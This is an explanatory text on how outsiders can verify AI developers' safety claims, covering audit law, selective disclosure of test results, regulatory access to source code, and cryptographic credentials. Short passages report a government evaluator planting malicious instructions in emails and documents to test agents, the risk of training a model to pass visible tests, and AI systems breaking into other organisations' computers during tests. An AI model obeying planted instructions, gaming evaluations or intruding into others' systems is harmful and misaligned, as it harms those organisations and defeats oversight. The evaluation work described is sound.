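Illinois's SB 315 was the first US state law to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* classes this as a policy commitment that developers define for themselves, not a duty to have an audit.

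The rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these developers must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Because each developer writes its own framework, a favourable audit shows mainly that the developer has done what it said it would do.

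The Act settles some matters that the accord leaves open. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The audit report must list the staff involved and any conflicts of interest among them.

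These rules forbid the crudest arrangements, such as a bonus for a clean report, but they let the developer choose the auditor and decide each year whether to rehire it. The Act does not define "financial interest". On an ordinary reading, the term covers shares or a loan but not the hope of next year's contract, which gave Gujarat's auditors their reason to be lenient. The audit rules also do not limit how many years in a row an auditor may serve, although even Gujarat's old system did. Nor do they provide for anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work.

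The auditor gets much better access than the public or the state. The developer must give it all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

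DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. An official who suspected that an auditor had been too lenient would therefore have to start from the developer's redacted copy. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, so at least one named person has a reputation at stake. But the same section's ban on materially false statements applies only to developers. Someone who relied on a careless audit would need another legal basis for a claim against the auditor, as PIP's patients did.

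## Voluntary disclosure and cherry-picking: what a firm's silence tells the verifier

Most firms have no duty like the one Illinois will impose on large AI developers, so they choose which audits and test results to publish. A client therefore often has to judge a firm that has published nothing on the point that matters. Suppose the purchasing company advertises how fast its agent is but not how often the agent breaks the 500-euro limit. Two economists showed in 1981 that the client would be wrong to treat this silence as neutral and assume that the agent is about average, though only under strict conditions.

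### Why silence should unravel

Suppose many companies sell purchasing agents whose quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its agent's score and can prove it for free. Clients can't see the scores, and they pay one euro for each point they expect an agent to have.

If every company stays silent, clients expect a score of 50 and pay 50 euros. Every company with a score above 50 would then gain by proving it, and one with a score of 80 would gain 30 euros. Once these companies have disclosed, the silent ones have scores between 0 and 50, so clients pay them only 25 euros. A company with a score of 40 was content with 50 euros, but now it does better by disclosing.

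| Step | Scores of the silent companies | What clients pay a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | €50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | €25 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | €12.50 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | €6.25 |
| 8 | 0 to 0.8 | €0.39 |

The silent group halves at each step until only a company with a score of zero has nothing to gain from disclosing it. Economists call this unravelling. Companies and clients can work out in advance where it ends, so the steps need not happen in real time.

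Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, buyers can conclude it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, they can conclude the box is empty. The argument works even for a monopolist. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them.

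If the result held everywhere, a law against lying would be enough, and a legal duty to disclose would add nothing. But it needs all of these assumptions:

- Sellers cannot lie. Grossman has in mind claims that anyone can check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. "This agent is trustworthy" would not qualify.
- Disclosing a fact and checking it cost nothing.
- Sellers know their own quality, and buyers know that they do.
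- Buyers agree on what counts as better.
- Buyers can take in everything the seller discloses, and they assume the worst about anything missing.

Milgrom acknowledges that his version assumes an extreme form of verification, in which the buyer can check each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know". In practice, a client can rarely check that statement.

### When silence survives

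Suppose that proving a score costs 10 euros. A company with score *t* is indifferent between proving it and joining a silent group with scores from 0 to *t* when

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Companies with scores below 20 stay silent, and clients pay them 10 euros, their average score. A company with a score of 15 would keep only 5 euros after paying for the proof. In general, the cut-off is twice the cost of the proof, so at a cost of 50 euros or more no company discloses.

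For a firm with secrets, the cost of disclosure includes any losses from what competitors and fraudsters learn. If the proof also exposed the prices at which the agent stops haggling, and the company lost another 25 euros as a result, the total cost would rise to 35 euros and the cut-off to 70. A company with a respectable score of 65 would then stay silent. A method that proved the score without exposing the prices would bring the cut-off back to 20, giving clients much better reason to distrust a company that stayed silent.

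A firm may also be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Asseyer and Weksler (2022), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, use a structure that the economist Ronald Dye introduced in 1985, in which some sellers know their quality and others do not. Suppose that 100 of 900 companies have never tested their agents and cannot prove this. The other 800 know their scores, and the 200 with scores below 25 hide them. The silent group then consists of 100 untested agents with an average score of 50 and 200 bad ones with an average of 12.5. Clients pay

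(100 × 50 + 200 × 12.5) / 300 = 25 euros,

so a company that knows its score is 24 has no reason to reveal it. The bad companies gain at the expense of the untested ones, whose agents are worth twice what clients pay. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes a similar point about witnesses, because a listener often cannot tell whether a witness is hiding a fact or never knew it.

The client can make this excuse harder to use by asking the company to sign a statement that it holds no test results on the 500-euro limit. A company with a bad result would then have to lie in writing or refuse to sign, and the client could learn more from a refusal than from silence. The statement would not help if the company had avoided testing because it feared the result. In that case, the client has to require a test.

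Even when sellers know their quality and can disclose it for free, buyers may not draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender saw a number from one to five and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. Under complete unravelling, only senders with a one would stay silent, and receivers would guess one whenever the sender said nothing.

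Jin and colleagues found that senders reported favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones, and that many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence when players did not get repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. A client who buys one purchasing agent every few years gets very little feedback, while a regulator that sees hundreds of firms could learn faster.

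### A certifier that reveals almost nothing

An outside certifier can examine the agent and publish the score, but this may not solve the problem, because the certifier also decides how much to publish. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard.

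The numbers above show why. Suppose the certifier publishes exact scores for a fee. Its most profitable fee is 25 euros, which the companies with scores above 50 are willing to pay, so it earns an average of 12.50 euros per company in the market. Now suppose it gives every company that pays the same certificate, whatever the score. Clients pay 50 euros for a certified agent, the average of them all, and nothing for an uncertified one, because they assume the worst. Every company will then pay a fee of 49 euros to avoid looking worthless. The certifier earns almost four times as much, and clients learn nothing about any agent. (Every agent in this example is worth something, so the minimal standard is zero.)

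The certifier exploits the clients' suspicion of silence, which also made sellers disclose in the earlier example. According to Lizzeri, competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In Gujarat, competition among auditors helped to make their reports worse because the auditors could compete by reporting falsely, whereas Lizzeri's certifiers report truthfully and compete over how much to reveal.

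The result is also weaker when sellers can improve their products. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier must then reveal some information to give sellers a reason to improve them. A company that receives the same certificate whether it scores 30 points or 90 has no reason to spend money on a better approval module.

Many certificates are coarse. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels: the voluntary Energy Star, which indicates only that a product meets a standard, and the mandatory EnergyGuide, which gives its exact energy use. Certifiers that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep the exact test results confidential. Greed isn't the only possible reason, since a coarse grade can bring in firms that would otherwise reveal nothing. A company with a middling score might refuse an examination that would publish a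 60 but accept one that would publish a pass.

CAICT, a Chinese state research institute that tests AI models, may face a similar trade-off. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models but that most of the published results don't name the models. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part, and naming the worst models could make companies less willing.

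### Passing one test in twenty by luck

A company that does publish results can still choose the best ones. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few of the seller's results. The seller shows the best of them, and a rational buyer assumes every hidden result is no better than the worst one shown. If the purchasing company ran 20 tests and shows scores of 98, 97 and 95, the client should assume the other 17 scores are at most 95. But the client can do this only if it knows there were 20 tests. A client who thinks there were three will take the scores as typical.

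With pass/fail tests, a bad system can look good through luck alone. Suppose that an agent which often breaks the limit still has a 5% chance of passing a given test, because the test happens to include few of the requests that confuse it. If the company runs *n* independent tests, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If a system has a 5% chance of passing each independent test, its chance of passing at least one is 40% for 10 tests and about 64% for 20. The company can then show the client an authentic report of a test the system did pass.

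A pass is much weaker evidence for the client when companies can hide failed tests. Suppose there are 100 good agents that always pass and 100 bad ones that each have a 5% chance of passing any one test. If each agent takes one test, all the good agents and about five bad ones pass, so an agent that passes has about a 95% chance of being good. If companies can test each agent 20 times and show only a pass, about 64 bad agents also get through, and the chance drops to 61%.

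Twenty real tests are seldom fully independent. An agent that fails because it misreads one kind of invoice will probably fail again on similar invoices, so the true figure may be well below 64%. But automated tests cost little to run, and a company can also vary the prompt, the sample of requests or the model's settings between attempts. The same bias arises without any intent to deceive when an engineer fixes what looks like a faulty test after each failure and stops at the first pass.

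### What AI developers publish and omit

Most leading AI developers now publish a good deal about safety. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that seven publish quantitative safety metrics and six compare the safety of different versions. Anthropic's report on its model Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long, and xAI used the model card for Grok 4.1 to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

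The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to the model in 31 cases (3.6%), and the result was available by launch in only nine of them. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure. The companies may have tested these models privately, so readers cannot tell an untested model from one that did badly, as in Dye's model. Companies that publish nothing may still report to the state. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires of these firms and noted that the country's rules include mandatory incident reporting.

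Developers omit some subjects more often than others. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) searched the documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators for information about child sexual abuse material. Among those with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on the subject, and several popular systems, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card. As the paper notes, a developer may have safeguards that it does not document. One reason could be that a detailed description would help people get around them, which makes disclosure costly in the sense worked out above.

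Published results are often hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Such differences do not prove cherry-picking. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that developers may use different versions, tools or settings for the same benchmark. But a developer could also try several settings and publish the best score, and readers would need to know the settings to notice. Reuel and colleagues compared developers' and outsiders' reports of matching results, and found that developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic fields needed to reproduce a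 result, while outsiders had filled in 16.6%.

These studies all count what developers published or left out, but they cannot show how many unfavourable results developers obtained and withheld, because that would require records from inside the companies.

### Fixing the test before anyone knows the result

A reporting standard makes some omissions visible, because readers know which entries to expect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes one for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities and names selective testing and reporting as a problem. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that cherry-picking would be harder to sustain if model cards had to agree with the developer's usage policy and licence. Such a requirement may expose contradictions, but a developer that writes all three documents can omit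 the same failed test from each. The paper also recommends outside audits.

The client and the company can agree on the test in advance, so that a bad agent gets only one 5% chance of a lucky pass. Their plan might specify version 3 of the agent, 200 purchase requests and a single run, with a pass only if the agent makes no unapproved payment above 500 euros. It should also set a date by which the company must report the result, whatever it is.

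The company may not want to publish such a plan, because the requests could give fraudsters ideas. It can instead publish a commitment to the plan and open it for the client after the test. The client can then check that nobody lowered the pass mark after seeing the result. Reuel and colleagues' reporting framework includes items for hashes of unpublished plans and for tests that were run but not reported.

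A commitment alone does not prevent cherry-picking. The company could publish 20 commitments to 20 different plans and open only the one that ended in a pass. The client therefore has to know how many commitments the company has made and count any still unopened at the deadline as failures.

The client needs the number of attempts for the arithmetic above, and a log of every attempt provides it. The company should not keep this log, because it could leave out its failures. A laboratory that holds the requests and runs the test itself can count the attempts reliably. The company can still practise in private on other requests, but a bad agent's chance of passing the official run remains 5%, provided that the company has not seen the official requests.

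The verifier can also choose the test itself. The Chinese developer Z.ai had not reported any results on agent security benchmarks for its model GLM-5.2, so CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, ran its own tests. It hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and measured how often agents carried them out.

CAISI tested each model with the best of 31 public attacks, which could have created the lucky-pass problem in reverse. The top attack out of 31 may rank first partly by luck and look more dangerous than it is. CAISI avoided this by using one set of scenarios to choose the attack and another to measure its success.

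The purchasing company's client could likewise write its own requests and mix them with ordinary ones, so that neither the agent nor the company could easily tell which were tests. The client would need the company's permission and a way to stop the payments before any money left the account. It would also have to guess where the agent is weak, unless someone let it see the prompts.

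## Confidential inspection: source-code rooms, legal access and information barriers

A public authority may be able to read the purchasing agent's prompts even if the client cannot. In a confidential inspection, the authority examines the internals and keeps what it sees from everyone else. The company doesn't choose the examiner, but it has to trust the authority with its secrets.

The simplest arrangement is a source-code room. The company puts its code on a computer with no network connection, and the examiners read it there without phones or cameras. US courts often order something similar in patent disputes, and Illinois will let AI developers impose comparable limits on their auditors. The examiners' right to see the code has to come from a law, a court order or a contract, because the room controls only how they see it.

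### When EU authorities may demand source code

The EU's AI Act puts detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores people's creditworthiness. National market surveillance authorities police products on sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as they need these for their work.

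Source code is harder to obtain. Under Article 74(13), the authority must give reasons and meet two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and it must have exhausted the tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

Suppose a financial supervisor suspects that a bank's scoring software treats women unfairly. The supervisor would have to start with the documents and data. If its tests showed that women got lower scores than similar men but not why, it could argue that it needed the source code. The bank could reply that a few more tests would be enough. Even if the supervisor won, it might not get the model weights, the learned numbers that determine the scores, because Article 74(13) doesn't mention them.

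The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. The dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (Article 78) | 2 August 2025 |
| Access to source code (Article 74) and evaluation of general-purpose models (Article 92) | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for systems with a high-risk use, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
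| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Authorities can therefore already demand source code, but they will have little use for this power before December 2027, because the requirements they would check the code against do not apply until then. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market at that point must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

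The same regulation makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole enforcer for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office can demand source code from these providers on the same two conditions. It can also enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, but only in the EU. It would have to order a developer to provide access to code kept on a server in California.

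None of this is likely to help the client in the running example, because buying office supplies is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The client would have to negotiate a right of inspection in its contract.

### The duty to keep what they learn secret

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities, assessors and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against intruders, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy. The article also preserves the exceptions in EU trade-secret law, such as the one for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

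Article 78 protects a company through legal duties and ordinary computer security. An official who leaked the code would break the law, but the company could not make its code secret again.

### Inspecting general-purpose models

The AI Office has wider powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. It must first consult a board of member states, but it does not have to exhaust other tests before asking for source code.

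Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask a provider for access to the model weights and the servers that host the model, and for every level of access its own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off any logs that would record what the examiners do. Secrecy here protects the examiner as well as the company, because the provider cannot train its model to pass tests it cannot see.

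The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with the provider, and what contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but doesn't choose one, so an expert has less to gain from leniency than the auditors Gujarat's plants hired under the old system.

Secrets also need protection if the case leads to a fine. The accused provider has a right to see the evidence, which may include another company's confidential documents. The regulation lets a few named outside lawyers and technical experts read these documents in full, if necessary at the Commission's premises. These readers may not be employed by the provider, and they may not tell it what the documents contain. The provider gets redacted copies of the documents the Commission relies on.

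So far, the AI Office has mostly requested information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after the office had judged their voluntary documents insufficient. Both companies' AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the office's authority. If they are right, the office could examine a model on the market but not what the developer did with it before release.

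A company's answers to information requests are still its own account of itself. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges the EU to follow the requests with evaluations where necessary and to build the capacity to check developers' claims. The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks when a developer may redact the evaluators' report, and whether the report should state if the redactions affect its conclusions. Such a statement would help readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a password or a failed test.

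### Trade agreements that limit demands for code

Some governments have agreed not to demand source code as a condition of doing business. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each member from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by people or companies from the other two. According to the US consumer group Public Citizen (2025), a regulator or court can still obtain the code for a specific investigation or proceeding if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

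Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, contains a similar ban. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Companies may still agree by contract to provide source code, so the purchasing company's client could ask for it. A government may also order a company to change its code to comply with the law. But the article has no express exception for a regulator's investigation, so a regulator would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

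These clauses matter most for inspections before anything has gone wrong. Slot-machine regulators require the source code of every machine before they approve it. A country that required the same of all imported AI software would be imposing the kind of condition the clauses restrict. Under the USMCA, its regulator could still demand code in a specific case, but it might not be able to identify such a case without first seeing the code.

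Public Citizen fears that such rules will seriously hamper regulation of the technology industry. A supporter could answer that complaints and outside tests usually give a regulator enough reason to open an investigation. Without the clauses, a government could also use a safety rule as a pretext to get foreign companies' code and pass it to local competitors. The EU belongs to neither agreement, but Article 74(13) would fit the USMCA's exception fairly well, because the authority must give reasons for each request.

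### Huawei's inspection centre in Britain

Britain's experience with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei shows that full access to source code can still leave an important question open. In 2010, when officials were worried about Huawei's equipment in British phone networks, the company agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre. The centre is in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and is owned by Huawei's UK subsidiary, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

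Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and worked with GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency. The staff could examine both the equipment and its source code. Fortune (2019) reports that Huawei's newer laboratories in Germany and Belgium gave access only to network operators, not to intelligence agencies.

Huawei paid the inspectors, so a board chaired by the head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw their work to discourage leniency and reported to the government each year. The accounting firm Ernst & Young also audited the inspection centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, and found no major concern in the audit described in Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

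In its March 2019 report, the board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence (quoted in Skadden, 2019). The board did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. The centre may have been more candid than Gujarat's auditors because it faced no cheaper rival for Huawei's business and because the agency overseeing it had its own experts.

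But the board could not be sure that the code in Banbury was the code in the phone networks. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file of instructions that the equipment runs. To show that the installed binary came from the source code in Banbury, the centre itself had to compile that code and get an identical binary.

That works only if the build is repeatable, meaning that the same source code always produces the same binary. Otherwise, the date, a folder name or a different compiler version can change the result. A hash comparison like the casino inspector's would show only that the two files differed, so the centre couldn't tell whether the mismatch came from a harmless date or an extra function that nobody had shown it.

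Fortune reports that Huawei could not prove that the code it submitted was exactly the code in its equipment, partly because its development process was complex and outdated. Capacity Media quotes the NCSC as aiming for repeatable builds of all Huawei products in Britain, so that the centre could routinely match installed binaries to the source code it held. The NCSC also found that Huawei had too little control over security-critical software from other companies.

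Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued that finding these problems showed the centre was working. This is a fair defence of the centre, because outside tests might well have missed such faults, but a weak defence of the equipment. According to Digital Watch, the board's next report gave only limited assurance that Britain could manage the long-term security risks. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) then reported progress in matching binaries to source code during 2020 but no overall improvement towards the software quality the NCSC expected.

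By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. US sanctions had cut off Huawei's supply of some chips, and the NCSC expected the replacements to make its products harder to assess.

### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

British officials in Banbury could look at the code, but an inspector checking nuclear weapons may not be allowed to see them at all. Suppose a treaty requires a country (the host) to dismantle 100 warheads. The inspector has to make sure that each one is real, because the host could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. But the host won't let a foreign inspector learn how its warheads work.

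One solution is an information barrier, in which a detector measures the radiation from the object and a closed computer analyses the measurement and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification* that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex and hard for both sides to trust. The host has to be sure that the computer doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has rigged it to show green. Each side has reason to suspect a device that the other has supplied or handled unsupervised.

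*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to avoid measuring the secret at all. It applies the zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographers developed for digital data, to a physical object. The protocol compares each object with a reference warhead, called the template, and shows whether the two match.

A machine fires neutrons through the object at detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts form a picture like an X-ray. That picture would reveal the design. The detectors contain tiny droplets, and a neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The detectors need no electronics. The bubbles remain, so the host can add some before the inspection. Glaser and Goldston (2015) describe how the host secretly preloads the detectors with a "negative" of the template's picture.

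For example, suppose the two sides agree that each of three detectors should end with 1,000 bubbles. Neutrons would produce 200, 700 and 400 bubbles in the detectors behind the template, so the host preloads 800, 300 and 600.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preloaded by the host | 800 | 300 | 600 |
| Added behind a genuine warhead | 200 | 700 | 400 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
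| Added behind a dummy with less metal in front of detector 1 | 350 | 700 | 400 |
| **Total for the dummy** | **1,150** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

The inspector sees only the totals. A genuine warhead gives 1,000 everywhere, which the inspector knew in advance, so the result reveals nothing about the design.

In practice, the counts vary by chance. A count that averages *N* typically varies by about √*N*, so totals of 1,000 vary by about 32. The dummy's extra 150 bubbles are almost five times that and would stand out. Glaser and Goldston's simulations use up to 5,000 counts per detector, which makes smaller percentage differences detectable.

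Chance variation in the totals could reveal the design. If the host preloaded exactly 800 and 300 bubbles every time, only the neutrons from the inspection would vary, so the first total would vary by √200 ≈ 14 and the second by √700 ≈ 26. An inspector who saw enough measurements could work out the hidden counts from the size of this variation. The host therefore has to let the preloaded numbers vary by chance in the same way as neutron counts. Every total for a genuine warhead then varies by √1,000 ≈ 32, whatever its design.

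### Why the inspector chooses at random

A dishonest host could try to preload the detectors to suit the dummy. With preloads of 650, 300 and 600 bubbles, the dummy in the table would also give 1,000 everywhere. The host therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors before it knows where the inspector will use them. The inspector then picks at random which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the object under test.

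If the host has prepared one set for the template and one for the dummy, there is a 50% chance that the inspector places them as the host intended. If the inspector swaps them, detector 1 shows 650 + 200 = 850 behind the template and 1,150 behind the dummy. If both sets are the same, one of the two objects will give the wrong total. The host therefore has at most a 50% chance of passing each round. With fresh detectors and a new random choice each time, its chance of passing five rounds is at most 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston give the inspector's confidence as 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

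The 2014 results came from computer simulations. Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, including Glaser and Goldston, then built a working version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used neutrons and bubble detectors to compare arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. The experiment showed that the method can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. It did not test how well the method works on real warheads, which emit their own radiation and differ slightly even within the same type.

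Such differences matter because the protocol protects the design only when the objects match. The inspector can infer from the total of 1,150 in the table that the object has less material in front of detector 1 than the template does. A host whose warheads varied slightly could therefore reveal information without cheating. Two different objects can also produce the same image from one direction, so the inspector needs to measure from several angles.

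### Trusting the template

The remaining problem is confirming that the template is genuine. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) call the method "template matching", and a match shows only that an object is the same as the template. If the template is a dummy, the test will pass identical dummies and reject real warheads.

The inspector can reduce this risk by taking the template from a deployed missile, chosen at random during a visit at short notice. A country that relies on its missiles to deter an attack has a strong reason to keep real warheads on them. If the host had still put dummies on 10% of its missiles, one random choice would have a 10% chance of picking a dummy, but three independent choices would have only a 0.1% chance of picking only dummies. The inspector can use the same protocol to compare the three warheads and, if they all match, keep one as the template. Seals and cameras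 then have to stop the host from replacing it between inspections.

Matching hashes have the same limit. They could show that the purchasing agent's prompt is identical to a reference copy, but not that the reference copy is good. The company has no equivalent of a deployed missile, a situation in which its own interests would give it a reason to use a good prompt, so someone would have to examine the reference copy.

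## Credentials that reveal only chosen facts

After an assessor examines the purchasing agent, the client may want to know whether the agent keeps to the 500-euro limit, while an insurer may want to know how often it paid fake invoices. The assessor can sign all its findings once, and the company can later choose which ones to show each party. This is simpler than writing a separate certificate for each party, which would require the company to go back to the assessor with every new request.

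An ordinary digital signature does not let a company reveal only chosen facts from a signed document. The signer computes the signature from the whole document with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the company blacked out one line, the document would no longer match the signature.

### Signing a list of hashes

In the SD-JWT standard, by Fett and colleagues, the issuer signs hashes of the facts instead of the facts themselves. Suppose the assessor records five findings about the agent and the company wants to show the client only two. (The salts and hashes below are invented and shortened.)

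| Field | Value | Salt | Hash | Shown to the client? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent version | 3 | k7Qd | 91be | Yes |
| Approval rule held in all tests | Yes | Zm2x | 04fa | Yes |
| Fake invoices paid, out of 200 | 4 | p9Rt | c37d | No |
| Underlying model | Model X | Lw5a | 5e18 | No |
| Bank that holds the account | Bank Y | u3Hc | a960 | No |

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each field, the assessor picks a new random value, called a salt. It joins the salt, the field's name and its value into one short text and hashes that text.
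2. The assessor shuffles the five hashes into a list, adds its own name and the expiry date in plain text, and signs the whole.
3. The company receives the signed list and all five texts.
4. To show two fields, the company sends the client the signed list and the two texts for those fields.
5. The client checks the signature with the assessor's public key. It then hashes the two texts and looks for the results, 91be and 04fa, in the list. If either is missing, the client rejects the certificate. It ignores the three hashes that are left over.

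The company cannot change a value, because the new text would have a different hash. The client must also check that the public key belongs to the assessor, since anyone can create a key and sign a favorable certificate with it.

A competitor that obtains the certificate described so far could present it as its own. The assessor can prevent this by including the company's public key in the signed part. The client then sends the company a fresh random number, and the company uses the matching private key to sign that number, the client's name and a hash of everything it is showing. A competitor without the private key cannot produce this signature. According to Fett and colleagues, the client has to decide beforehand whether to require the signature, because a thief could leave it out.

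### Why every fact needs its own salt

Without salts, the client could guess hidden fields, just as a supplier could guess the agent's haggling price from an unsalted hash. The client would have to try at most 201 values, from 0 to 200, to discover that the agent paid four fake invoices.

The salt makes each hash a commitment. Fett and colleagues recommend salts of at least 128 random bits. With 128 bits, the client would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each possible value, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion hashes per second. Each field needs its own salt because the company reveals the salt whenever it shows a field. If the whole certificate used one salt, the client could use it to guess the hidden fields.

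The number of hashes in the list can also reveal information. If certificates normally have five hashes and this one has six, the client may suspect that the assessor recorded an extra problem. To hide the true count, the issuer can add decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that correspond to no field. Decoys protect a patient whose credential would otherwise reveal an extra medical record, but they also make it harder for a client to notice that a company is hiding something.

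### Showing one entry from a log of a million

A list of hashes becomes unwieldy when there are many facts. Suppose the company's bank signs a log of a million payments and the company wants to show the client one of them. At 32 bytes per hash, the client would have to download 32 megabytes to check a single payment.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by hashing the hashes in pairs. With four payments, the bank computes a salted hash for each, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and then

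*h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄), root = H(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄).

The bank signs only the root. To show payment 3, the company sends the client that payment with its salt, plus *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The client computes *h*₃ from the payment, *h*₃₄ from *h*₃ and *h*₄, and the root from *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄. If the result matches the signed root, payment 3 was in the log.

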